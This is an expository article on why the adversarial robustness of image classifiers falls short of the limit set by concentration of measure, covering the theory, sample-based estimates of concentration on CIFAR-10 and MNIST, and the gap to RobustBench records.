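# Why adversarial robustness falls short of the limit set by data concentration

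## Adversarial risk, concentration of measure and the limit it sets

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, gives the common example of a vision system that reads a stop sign as a speed-limit sign after a small perturbation. Christian Szegedy's and Battista Biggio's groups both described the phenomenon in 2013. Many defences followed, and new attacks soon broke most of them.

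By 2018 these failures had led several theorists to ask whether robust classifiers can exist. Their main tool was concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional probability distributions in which any set that holds even a modest share of the probability lies within a short distance of nearly all the rest. If a classifier errs on such a set, nearly every input lies close to an error. The consequences are severe for some distributions but appear to be mild for photographs. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) estimated that concentration permits a robust accuracy above 93% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, but no trained model has come close to that.

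### Attacks, budgets and adversarial training

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attacker may make to an input, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ0 norm counts the altered values, ℓ1 adds up the sizes of the alterations, ℓ2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, and ℓ∞ is the largest alteration to any single value. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞. Each image has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, and the attacker may change each of them by about 3% of that range. Changing every value by the full budget moves the image by about 1.74 in ℓ2.

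Most attacks follow a gradient. A classifier with parameters θ has a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the model gives little weight to the correct label y of the input x. Training changes θ to lower the loss. An attacker holds θ fixed and changes x to raise it. The usual method, projected gradient descent, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves back to the nearest permitted point if the step has left the budget, and repeats. With an ℓ∞ budget and step size η, one step for the perturbation δ is

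δ ← clip( δ + η · sign(∇_δ L(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε ),

where "clip" cuts every entry back into the range from −ε to ε.

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. It aims at the parameters that minimise the average loss under the worst permitted perturbation:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(‖δ‖ ≤ ε) L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

At each step, the attack perturbs the current batch of images, and an ordinary update then adjusts θ to improve the model on the perturbed images with their original labels. A few gradient steps only approximate the inner maximum, so a model can withstand the attack used in training and still fail against a better one.

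The same problem affects measurement. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which no perturbation within the budget causes an error, but nobody can try every perturbation. Researchers mostly report results against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the RobustBench leaderboard also uses. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their step size automatically and maximize different losses. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. Square Attack changes square patches at random, keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error, and needs no gradient. An image counts toward the score only if all four attacks fail. They may still miss a perturbation that works, so the reported figure can overestimate true robust accuracy.

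### From clean error to adversarial risk

Suppose that inputs come from a probability distribution μ and that every input x, perturbed ones included, has one true label f\*(x). The error region of a classifier f is the set of inputs where it disagrees with the truth:

E = { x : f(x) ≠ f\*(x) }.

The probability of that set, μ(E), is the clean error (or risk), written α. The ε-expansion of a set A, written A_ε, is the set of all points within distance ε of A.

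When can an attacker with budget ε cause an error on the input x? He needs a point within ε of x at which f is wrong, which means a point of E within ε of x. That is exactly the condition for x to lie in E_ε. The adversarial risk, the share of inputs on which some permitted perturbation produces an error, is therefore

AdvRisk_ε(f) = μ(E_ε).

The architecture of the model and the way it learned matter only through the size and shape of E. The concentration function is the smallest probability that an expansion can have when the set itself has probability at least α:

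h(α, ε) = inf { μ(A_ε) : μ(A) ≥ α }.

Since E is one of the sets over which the infimum runs, it follows at once that

AdvRisk_ε(f) ≥ h(α, ε).

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) states the theorem in this form and introduces intrinsic robustness, the highest robust accuracy that any classifier in a given family can reach. For the family of all classifiers with clean error at least α, intrinsic robustness equals the concentration limit, 1 − h(α, ε). The inequality shows that it cannot be higher. It is no lower because, for any set A with probability at least α, a classifier that errs exactly on A belongs to the family and has A as its error region. The probability of every expansion in the infimum is therefore the adversarial risk of some classifier in the family.

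Mahloujifar et al. and Prescott et al. both warn that finding the imagined classifier with a learning algorithm may be far harder than showing that it exists. The gap is the concentration limit minus the robust accuracy of the best trained model, at the same clean error, norm and budget. Even where the limit is exact, the gap may therefore come from the training data, the model or the training method.

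Some papers, including *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023), use "concentrated" in a different sense, to describe data that lie in small regions of the input space. This kind of concentration helps robustness.

### The Gaussian case

For most distributions nobody knows h. For the standard Gaussian, in which every coordinate is an independent normal variable with standard deviation 1, an exact formula exists. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives, for ℓ2 distance,

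h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. A half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary, attains this minimum.

With a clean error of 5% and a budget of one standard deviation, the best possible error region is the set of points whose first coordinate lies below −1.645, which is Φ⁻¹(0.05). Expanding this region by the budget moves its boundary to −0.645 and raises its probability to Φ(−0.645), about 26%. No classifier with 5% clean error can have a lower adversarial risk at this budget, so the concentration limit is 74%. If the same 5% of errors sit in two tails, with 2.5% on either side, the boundaries move from ±1.96 to ±0.96 and the adversarial risk is 34%. With a clean error of 50% and the same budget, the lowest possible adversarial risk is Φ(1), about 84%.

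The formula does not include the number of dimensions, so a budget of 3.29 standard deviations turns 5% clean error into 95% adversarial risk in any dimension. But a typical Gaussian point in n dimensions has a length of about √n standard deviations, so the attacker needs a smaller relative change as n grows. With 3,072 coordinates, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, the length is about 55, and the attacker needs to move the input by only 6% of it.

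Images are not standard Gaussian noise, so Prescott and colleagues extended the inequality to Gaussians with unequal and correlated coordinates. For ℓ2 distance, the budget ε in the formula becomes ε divided by the largest standard deviation in any direction. The best error region is still a half-space, with its boundary perpendicular to the direction of greatest variance. A distribution with a very large standard deviation in one direction can therefore have an error region that is far from most inputs.

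### Which classifiers the limit binds, and whose label counts

The inequality does not constrain a classifier that makes no errors, because its error region is empty and so is any expansion of that region. A classifier could therefore escape the limit by eliminating its errors, but the Gaussian formula shows that reducing them improves the limit slowly. An attacker needs at most 1.64 standard deviations to cause errors on half of all inputs when the clean error rate is 5%, and may need 4.75 when it is one in a million. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 50,000 increases the distance less than threefold.

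The derivation also counts an attack as successful when the prediction is wrong for the perturbed input, f(x′) ≠ f\*(x′). Benchmarks cannot use this rule because nobody has labelled the perturbed images, so they compare the prediction with the original image's label and count an error when f(x′) ≠ f\*(x). In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody call the first rule error-region risk and the second corrupted-instance risk. They add a third, prediction-change risk, which ignores the true label and counts any change of output, f(x′) ≠ f(x).

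Error-region risk and corrupted-instance risk are equal as long as no perturbation within the budget changes the true label. They can differ once the budget is large enough to move an input across a true class boundary. Suppose the inputs are again standard Gaussian, the true label is the sign of the first coordinate, and the classifier is perfect. Its error-region risk is zero at every budget. But with a budget of one standard deviation, an attacker can move 68% of inputs across the boundary, where the classifier's correct answer differs from the original label. A benchmark with that budget would therefore report 32% robust accuracy for a perfect classifier. Conversely, a model that keeps its answer after the true class has changed passes the benchmark, although its answer is now wrong.

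Most authors assume that small perturbations don't change a photograph's true label, which makes the limit comparable with benchmark scores. The derivation also requires each input to have a single true label, so, as Prescott and colleagues note, it does not cover problems in which the same input can have different labels.

### How the impossibility theorems arose

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) starts from a toy problem in which a classifier must tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and have radii 1 and 1.3. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million random test points, but a gradient attack still found some. The attack stayed on the sphere where it started, so the true label could not change. On the inner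 sphere, the nearest error it found was on average 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

An isoperimetric inequality for the sphere explains this. Among error regions of a given size, a round cap has the greatest average distance from points on the sphere. In high dimension, most of the sphere's area lies near the equator, and even a cap with 1% of the area reaches almost to the equator. If a model classifies a share p < 1 of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to its nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three architectures to test this bound. It limits average distance, whereas the later theorems limit adversarial risk, but distances in these experiments varied little from point to point. Wherever the error rate was large enough to measure,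 the average distance came close to the theoretical maximum. There was therefore no gap to explain on the spheres, but Gilmer and colleagues already saw one on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

The spheres also illustrate that the limit does not apply to perfect classifiers. A network with quadratic units and an unlimited supply of training points learned an exact boundary and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, the same network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but its boundary was badly warped along most axes and it had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a different method, which links nearby points in a graph, yields a near-perfect robust classifier on this problem from a modest amount of data.

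Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, used a model closer to real images. They assumed that a smooth function, the generator, turns a Gaussian random vector with d entries into an image, as some image-generating networks do. A classifier of images then divides up the Gaussian space, where the isoperimetric inequality applies, and smoothness ensures that a short step in that space changes the image only slightly. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L and no class has more than half of the probability, then for more than 80% of images some perturbation of size 2L changes the prediction. A typical image, after rescaling, has norm of about √d, so the perturbation is small relative to the image when L is much smaller than √d.

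Fawzi and colleagues counted any change of prediction, so their theorem applies even to classifiers that make no errors. However, some of the perturbations may change the true class. They inferred from the theorem that if human vision withstands small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional input. Their upper bound on robustness for CIFAR-10 was loose, at least ten times the robustness of the networks they tested.

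Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped the generator and assumed only that each class has a bounded probability density on a sphere or a cube. They counted errors against the class of the original input, as benchmarks do, and so their result needs no clean error either. On the unit sphere in n dimensions, take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere. With probability at least

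1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

a random point of that class is either misclassified already or within ε of a point with another predicted label. Here V is the highest density of the class relative to the uniform distribution. For a class that spreads evenly over half of the sphere in 500 dimensions, V is 2, and at ε = 0.1 the bound is about 90%.

If a class occupies a tiny part of the space, V is enormous and the bound drops below zero. The bound's usefulness also depends on the norm. On the unit cube, which contains all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the main bound for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ is 1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε), where U is the highest density of the class. This is useful for ℓ2 because distances in the cube grow with √n. For ℓ∞ at the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, it is negative even for a uniform class, which has U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues note this weakness and give a tighter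 version, which helps when the classifier assigns some class a very small share of the cube.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved the general theorem in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. It applies to any distribution, whatever its geometry, in which every set with at least half of the probability has an expansion that covers nearly everything. Suppose that the ε-expansion of every such set leaves out less probability than the clean error. If at most half of the inputs lay within ε of the error region, the remaining inputs would have probability at least one half. Their expansion would then have to overlap the error region, so at least one of them would lie within ε of an error, which is a contradiction. An attacker with budget ε can therefore cause errors on more than half of the inputs, and doubling the budget to 2ε extends this to nearly all of them. The earlier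 bound in terms of h is a sharper restatement of this argument.

Many familiar spaces form what mathematicians call normal Lévy families, in which the part that an expansion by b leaves out shrinks at least as fast as exp(−k·b²·n) for some constant k, when distances are scaled so that typical points are about 1 apart. A classifier with any fixed error rate is then vulnerable to perturbations of order 1/√n. Examples include the sphere, the Gaussian and the cube under Euclidean distance, and lists of independent symbols when distance is the share of symbols that differ. The group of rotations is another example, and *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) is based on isoperimetric inequalities on that group. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody suspected that natural probability spaces are more likely than not to belong to such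 families, but they left the question of whether photographs do to future work.

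## Measured concentration of image datasets and the size of the gap

The impossibility theorems matter for photographs only to the extent that their distribution is concentrated. Mahloujifar and colleagues introduced a general method for measuring this concentration in 2019, and in 2021 Prescott and colleagues introduced a simpler one that gave much lower estimates. For CIFAR-10, at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255 and a clean error of 5%, the lowest adversarial risk that concentration seems to allow fell from 18.1% to 6.3%.

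### From a set of images to a concentration function

The concentration function h(α, ε) is hard to compute for photographs because nobody knows their probability distribution or can try every possible set.

A dataset helps with the first obstacle, because the share of its images in a set can serve as an estimate of the set's probability. But this estimate can be badly wrong if the search may use any set. For example, a set could consist of 5% of the training images and nothing else. Few photographs lie within 8/255 of one another, so expanding the set by that distance adds hardly any training images, and concentration seems almost absent. But the set would contain practically no new photographs, so its actual probability is far below 5%.

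Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore search only a family G of simple sets. For every set in the family, and for every expansion of such a set, the share of sample images must match the true probability to within a small margin δ. When it does, the smallest expansion in the sample, ĥ_G, satisfies

h_G(α − δ, ε) − δ ≤ ĥ_G(α, ε) ≤ h_G(α + δ, ε) + δ,

where h_G is the smallest expansion within the family under the true distribution.

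The requirement on expansions excludes many families. The sets that a neural network can define would be a natural choice, but no one knows how complex their expansions are. Mahloujifar and colleagues tried such sets anyway, and the results carried over poorly from training images to new ones. For ℓ∞ they instead used the space outside T hyperrectangles, which are boxes with one dimension for each colour value. For ℓ2 they used the union of T balls. They proved that the estimate converges to the true concentration function as T grows, if the number of samples grows at least as fast as T⁴. The proof gives no margin of error for 40 boxes and 50,000 images.

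### Hyperrectangles and balls

Even within these families, finding the best set is a hard combinatorial problem. The algorithm for ℓ∞ relies on the idea that errors do least damage in sparse parts of the data, far from the dense clusters where most images lie:

1. For each training image, compute the ℓ1 distance to its 50th nearest neighbour. A short distance indicates a dense part of the data.
2. Take the densest share q of the images and divide them into T clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns points to the nearest of T centres and keeps adjusting the centres.
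3. Cover each cluster with the smallest box around its centre, then push every face of the box outward by ε. The error region is everything outside the enlarged boxes.
4. Count the images outside the original boxes. An image inside an original box is safe, because no permitted perturbation can take it out of the enlarged box.
5. Adjust q by binary search to find the smallest count for which the error region still holds a share α of the images.

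On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best result used 40 boxes. The error region contained 5.9% of the test images, and its expansion contained 18.1%. The expansion contained only 13.7% of the training images, so the search had overfitted. Mahloujifar and colleagues chose the number of boxes by its result on the test images, which makes the estimate slightly too favourable.

They compared these figures with those of the adversarially trained models in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2018). The CIFAR-10 model had a clean error of 12.7%, so they repeated the search with α set to that value. They found a region with an adversarial risk of 29.2%, compared with 53.0% for the model. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the region's adversarial risk was 8.3% and the model's was 10.7%. The MNIST model thus seemed close to the limit, while the CIFAR-10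 model was about 24 percentage points away.

For ℓ2, the algorithm places balls one at a time, each centred on a training image. For every centre and radius, it counts the new images that the ball would add to the region and to its expansion, then keeps the ball with the smallest difference between the two counts. On CIFAR-10, five balls contained 5.14% of the test images, and expanding them by a budget of 0.49 raised this to only 5.83%. An earlier method from Gilmer and colleagues, which searches for half-spaces under the same norm, gives almost the same figure, 5.93%. On MNIST, the balls had a much lower adversarial risk than the half-spaces, 4.2% against 9.7% at a budget of 3.16. The best family of sets therefore depends on the dataset and the norm.

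### Half-spaces along principal components

Prescott and colleagues replaced the boxes with a single half-space. They had proved that for standard Gaussian data a half-space is the best error region under ℓ∞ as well as under ℓ2, as long as its boundary is perpendicular to a coordinate axis. A half-space is the set of points x with w·x + b ≤ 0, where the unit vector w gives the direction of the boundary and b its position. A point outside it lies at an ℓ∞ distance of exactly

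(w·x + b) / ‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w. The expansion is therefore another half-space, with a boundary that has moved by ε‖w‖₁.

An ℓ∞ attacker may change every colour value at once, so the half-space's boundary moves a long way if w gives all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image the same weight, which makes ‖w‖₁ about 55. If w puts all its weight on one value, ‖w‖₁ is 1 and the boundary moves much less. A half-space therefore makes a good error region, one that expands slowly, if w depends on few values and the images spread widely in the direction of w, so that few of them lie near the boundary.

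One example is the set of images in which one colour value is very low. The attacker can change that value by only 3% of its range. If the value followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25% of its range, a region containing 5% of the images would expand to contain 6.4%.

The algorithm searches for a compromise between spread and dependence on few values. It computes the principal components of the training images, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. It raises the entries of each component to increasing powers, keeps their signs and rescales the vector to length 1. Higher powers make the largest entries dominate, so the vector turns toward a coordinate axis. For each vector, the algorithm chooses b so that the half-space contains a share α of the training images. It then selects the half-space whose expansion contains the fewest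 images.

Prescott and colleagues searched on one half of each dataset and measured the result on the other half (30,000 new images for CIFAR-10), repeating this with five random splits. They also tested both methods, half-spaces and boxes, on Gaussian data with 784 coordinates, where the true value is known. With a budget of one standard deviation and α = 0.05, the true value is 26.0%. Half-spaces gave 26.4% and boxes gave 89.8%. About 1,000 samples were enough to bring the half-space estimate within one percentage point of the true value.

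The following table gives the adversarial risk of the best region under ℓ∞, as measured on test images.

| Dataset and α | Budget ε | Boxes (2019) | Half-spaces (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1% | 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.35% |
| | 0.2 | 5.9% | 1.52% |
| | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.75% |
| | 0.4 | 9.9% | 1.98% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 5% | 0.1 | 11.6% | 6.0% |
| | 0.2 | 14.8% | 6.8% |
| | 0.3 | 18.9% | 8.0% |
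| SVHN (house numbers), 5% | 0.01 | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| | 4/255 | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

The new figures showed that the 2018 model had looked nearly optimal on MNIST only because the first estimate of the limit was poor. At a budget of 0.3, the half-space contained 1.25% of the test digits, slightly more than the model's clean error of 1.20%. The half-space's adversarial risk was 1.75%, compared with 10.7% for the model, a gap of about 9 points.

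### Three sources of error in the estimate

To explain how the two methods could differ so much, Prescott and colleagues divide the error of any such estimate into three parts. Let A be the set that the algorithm returns and μ̂(A_ε) the share of sample images in its expansion. Then

h − μ̂(A_ε) = (h − h_G) + (h_G − ĥ_G) + (ĥ_G − μ̂(A_ε)),

with every h taken at the same α and ε. The first bracket is the modelling error, which arises because the family G may not contain the best set. The second is the finite-sample error, the difference between the sample and the true distribution. The third is the optimisation error, which arises when the algorithm misses the best set in the family.

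The modelling error can only make the estimate too high, because searching fewer sets cannot find a smaller minimum. The same is true of the optimisation error. Only the finite-sample error can make the estimate too low, and its size can be measured on new images.

A richer family reduces the modelling error but makes overfitting more likely and the search harder. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, overfitting explains only about 4 points of the 12-percentage-point gap between the two methods, because the boxes already had an adversarial risk of 13.7% on the training images. The rest must come from the shape of the boxes or from a poor search. Half-spaces are a much smaller family, but they gave a lower adversarial risk in every setting Prescott and colleagues tested.

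The half-space estimates have little room for improvement. An expansion contains the original set, so the concentration function is never smaller than α. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and α = 0.05, it lies between 5% and about 6.3%, so even a perfect search could raise the concentration limit by only about 1.3 percentage points.

### The gap from 2018 to 2026

The best model for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the April 2026 RobustBench list comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). It has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The list contains no entries from 2025 or 2026. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked the same model first. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust models in this category, none from after 2024.

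Measuring the gap requires the concentration limit at the model's own clean error, 6.3%. Prescott and colleagues give no estimate for that value, but their results imply one. Expanding a half-space twice by 8/255 has the same effect as expanding it once by 16/255. Their best half-space for 16/255 grew from 5.2% to 7.3% of the images. It must have contained about 6.3% or more after the first 8/255, since the best half-space for 8/255 contained 6.3% after expansion. A region with about 6.3% of the images can therefore expand to only 7.3% at 8/255. This gives a concentration limit of about 92.7% and a gap of 19 points.

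The gap for the 2018 model was between 27 and 43 points. RobustBench lists the model's clean accuracy as 87.14% and its robust accuracy as 44.04%. The robust accuracy is lower than the 47% in the original comparison because RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a stronger test. The boxes showed that a robust accuracy of at least 70.8% is possible at this clean error, and the limit cannot exceed the clean accuracy.

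The next table, drawn from the same RobustBench list, shows the record at the end of each year in which it rose. The last column gives the largest possible gap based on these measurements. For the 2024 model, the estimate is only one point lower than that maximum.

| Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 43.1 |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 30.2 |
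| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | 25.2 |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | 25.7 |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 22.2 |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 20.0 |

More than half of the improvement in robust accuracy came in the first year. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* notes that the best-performing models are often very large and come from industrial laboratories with big computing budgets. The record model also used 300 million synthetic training images.

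Some published scores are too high. Bunzel ranks a model called MeanSparse first, with a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, but RobustBench also records an attack that lowered it to 73.10%. That attack uses a smooth approximation in place of operations that gradients do not pass through properly. Another model, which has a differential equation as one of its layers, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers tried adversarial examples made for a related model.

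Comparing at the same clean error also leaves out of the gap the clean accuracy that robust models lose. Bunzel found that the best model without adversarial training reaches a clean accuracy of 99.5% on CIFAR-10, about six points above the most robust models. The concentration estimates do not imply that a robust classifier must lose those six points.

### Does concentration explain the vulnerability of trained models?

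The measurements support an argument that it does not, at least on CIFAR-10:

1. Some region with about 6.3% of the images has an expansion with only about 7.3% of them at 8/255.
2. A classifier that errs on exactly this region has an adversarial risk of 7.3%, so concentration does not force a higher risk at this clean error.
3. The best trained model with the same clean error has an adversarial risk of at least 26.3%.
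4. The benchmark and the theorem agree on what counts as an error.

If all of this is true, concentration can account for about one of the 20 points by which the model's adversarial risk exceeds its clean error.

The 7.3% estimate supports the argument even if the search missed the best region, because any region gives an upper bound on the concentration function, and the argument requires only an upper bound. A better region could only widen the gap. A failed search would not show that adversarial examples are inevitable, because a slower-growing region might still exist.

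The sampling error is small. For a fixed region and 30,000 new images, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the error in the region's measured share of images is below 0.8 percentage points with 95% confidence, for any distribution. The standard error for a share near 6% is 0.14 points. If the region's true share were 0.8 points smaller than measured and its expansion's share 0.8 points larger, the expansion would add 1.6 points more than measured, which is a small part of the gap.

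The general theorem for half-spaces is much less useful here because it covers every half-space at once, which requires on the order of n log n / δ² samples. For CIFAR-10 and a margin of 5 points, that is about 10 million images before multiplying by a constant. But the argument requires only the one half-space that the algorithm returned, and Prescott and colleagues measured it on images not used in the search.

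The classifier in the second premise is easy to define, but it may not be learnable. It gives the true label outside the region and a wrong label inside, so building it would require first having a perfect classifier, including for perturbed images, and then adding errors to it. The argument can rule out concentration as a barrier to robustness, but it cannot show that any training method would overcome the other barriers.

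A real classifier is also unlikely to confine its errors to images with, for example, one very dark colour value. It tends to err where classes are hard to tell apart, which is why estimates that take labels into account put the limit lower. The shape of the error region can make a great difference. In the Gaussian test, a half-space with 5.2% of the data expanded to 26%, while the space outside the boxes started with 6.2% and expanded to 90%. High-dimensional geometry may therefore still turn a model's small clean error into a large adversarial risk if its errors are badly placed, but it would then remain to explain why training places them there.

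The third premise is the safest, since attacks stronger than AutoAttack can only raise the measured adversarial risk.

The fourth is only approximately true. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* found that people score only about 90% on images that AutoAttack has perturbed, because some of these images no longer fit their original label. Part of the 19 points may therefore come from how the benchmark assigns labels.

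Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. Prescott and colleagues made the stronger claim that it is not an important factor. For CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the numbers support the stronger claim if it refers to the vulnerability that concentration makes unavoidable.

### Concentric spheres, where networks come close to the limit

In the concentric-spheres experiment, by contrast, the 60 networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to the limit, whether they learned from 1,000 points or from an unlimited supply. During training, the researchers repeatedly estimated each network's error rate from a million random points, and the average distance to the nearest error by running an attack from 100 points. On the inner sphere, the limit on this distance is 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and 0.21 at one in a million. Some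 measured distances were slightly above the limit because the estimates are noisy and the attack does not always find the nearest error.

Data on a sphere spread equally in every direction. Each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045, so a step of 0.1 in any direction covers more than two standard deviations. Photographs vary far more in some directions than in others. The CIFAR-10 half-space for 8/255 grew from 5.2% to 6.3%, and a step of only 0.09 standard deviations would have the same effect on Gaussian data.

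The network with quadratic units shows how a model can be accurate almost everywhere and still have errors close to typical points. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid:

a₁z₁² + a₂z₂² + … + a₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1.

Here z is a rotated version of the input. The network is perfect if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, most coefficients lay outside this range. But for a random point, the 500 squared coordinates are all small, and the sum depends mainly on the average coefficient, which was about right. An attacker can increase the coordinates whose coefficients are outside the range until the sum crosses the boundary.

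Gilmer and colleagues started one network with a perfect boundary and continued to minimise the average loss. The loss kept falling, but after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples. The network could therefore represent a perfect classifier, but training moved it away from one because rare errors have little effect on the average loss.

### Bounds from image generators

A region found in real data shows that the concentration limit is at least a certain height. Generative models offer bounds in the other direction. In its general form, the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues on smooth generators takes account of the number and size of the classes. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L, and the classifier assigns a share pᵢ of the images to class i, then the share of images whose prediction some perturbation of size η can change is at least

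Σᵢ [ Φ(aᵢ + η/L) − Φ(aᵢ) ], with aᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ).

The sum runs over the classes. For a perturbation of size L, the bound is 68% with two equally common classes and 89% with ten. It rises because more classes create more boundaries, so more images lie near one. The bound is exact if the generator stretches all distances by exactly L and the boundaries between classes are suitably placed flat surfaces in the Gaussian space.

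These perturbations turn one image that the generator can produce into another. Attackers in practice may use any image, which can only make their task easier. But Fawzi and colleagues proved that a simple change to the classifier limits this advantage to a factor of two. The modified classifier replaces each input with the nearest image that the generator can produce, and classifies that image. Suppose that an attacker moves a generated image x by a distance r. The replacement is at most r from the attacker's image, because x itself is that close, so it is within 2r of x. If the original classifier gives the same answer for every generated image within 2r of x, the attack fails.

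These bounds reveal little about the gap on real photographs. L is the most that the generator stretches distances anywhere in the Gaussian space, so the bound is loose if the generator usually stretches them less. The bound for CIFAR-10 was too loose to show whether the networks that Fawzi and colleagues tested were near the true limit. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to conditional generators, which also take a class label and so can describe data that fall into separate pieces. Prescott and colleagues object that both sets of results hold for the generator's own distribution, which may differ from that of real images. Fawzi and colleagues do give a version for approximate generators, which bounds average robustness when the two distributions are close in Wasserstein distance, the average distance that images from one distribution must be moved to obtain the other.

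### Datasets and norms without an estimate

The two sample-based methods have covered MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, which all consist of small images in ten classes. Neither Mahloujifar and colleagues nor Prescott and colleagues measured concentration for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, or ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Both are standard tests of robustness, and models do worse on them than on CIFAR-10. Bunzel reports average accuracies of 32% robust and 67% clean for 38 models on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, and 47% robust and 73% clean for 30 models on ImageNet at 4/255. Without an estimate of concentration, the differences between clean and robust accuracy give only an upper bound on the gap.

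ImageNet is also harder to measure. An image with 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so the matrix the algorithm uses to compute principal components would have about 23 billion entries. A first test could use a half-space that depends on only one colour value, which would take little computation because it doesn't need this matrix. If that value followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25, a half-space containing 22% of the images would contain about 24% after being expanded by 4/255. This suggests that concentration is mild on ImageNet too, but only a measurement on that dataset could confirm it.

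Among norms, ℓ∞ has the best coverage. Concentration under ℓ2 has been estimated with balls and with the half-spaces of Gilmer and colleagues, but Prescott and colleagues reported no ℓ2 results for image data. Their distance formula also has a version for ℓ1, which neither group tested. It does not extend to ℓ0, where the attacker may change a few colour values by any amount. If a region depended on a single colour value, such an attacker could bring every image into it by changing that value, so the region would be useless.

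## Ambiguous labels, overlapping classes and perturbations that change the class

The concentration limit of about 93% for CIFAR-10 depends only on where photographs lie in the input space. Shuffling all the labels at random would leave it unchanged, although no classifier could learn the shuffled task. Part of the gap between this limit and measured robustness may therefore not come from weaknesses in current classifiers. The limit may be too high, because it allows for classifiers that err only where no sensible classifier would. The benchmark may also understate robustness, if some perturbed images no longer fit their labels.

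### Error regions far from the class boundary

In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) use two Gaussian clusters to show how the limit can be too high. The clusters are centred at −θ and θ and have the same standard deviation in every direction. A flat boundary halfway between the centres separates the two true labels. They prove that the error region that expands least under ℓ2 perturbations is a half-space at the far end of one cluster.

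Suppose each cluster centre is two standard deviations from the boundary, the clean error is 5% and the budget is one standard deviation. The best error region starts 3.28 standard deviations from the boundary, and its expansion contains 19.5% of the inputs. A more ordinary classifier, which puts the boundary 0.74 standard deviations too far to one side, also has a clean error of 5%. Its adversarial risk is 27.7%, because its errors lie between the clusters and an attacker can reach them from both clusters.

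No ordinary training method would produce the classifier that attains the limit. It correctly classifies every hard input near the boundary but misclassifies inputs whose neighbours all share their label. Zhang and Evans point out that even a rule that copies the labels of the nearest training examples would classify those inputs correctly.

### A limit that takes ambiguous labels into account

Zhang and Evans therefore restrict the search to error regions with enough ambiguous images. Let η_y(x) be the share of human annotators who give the image x the label y, and let c(x) be the label that the dataset assigns to it. The label uncertainty of the image is

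u(x) = 1 − η_c(x)(x) + max over y ≠ c(x) of η_y(x).

The score is 0 if all annotators agree with the assigned label, 1 if they choose the assigned label and the most common alternative equally often, and 2 if they all agree on a different label. An image labelled "cat" that 90% of annotators call a cat and 7% call a dog has a score of (1 − 0.90) + 0.07 = 0.17.

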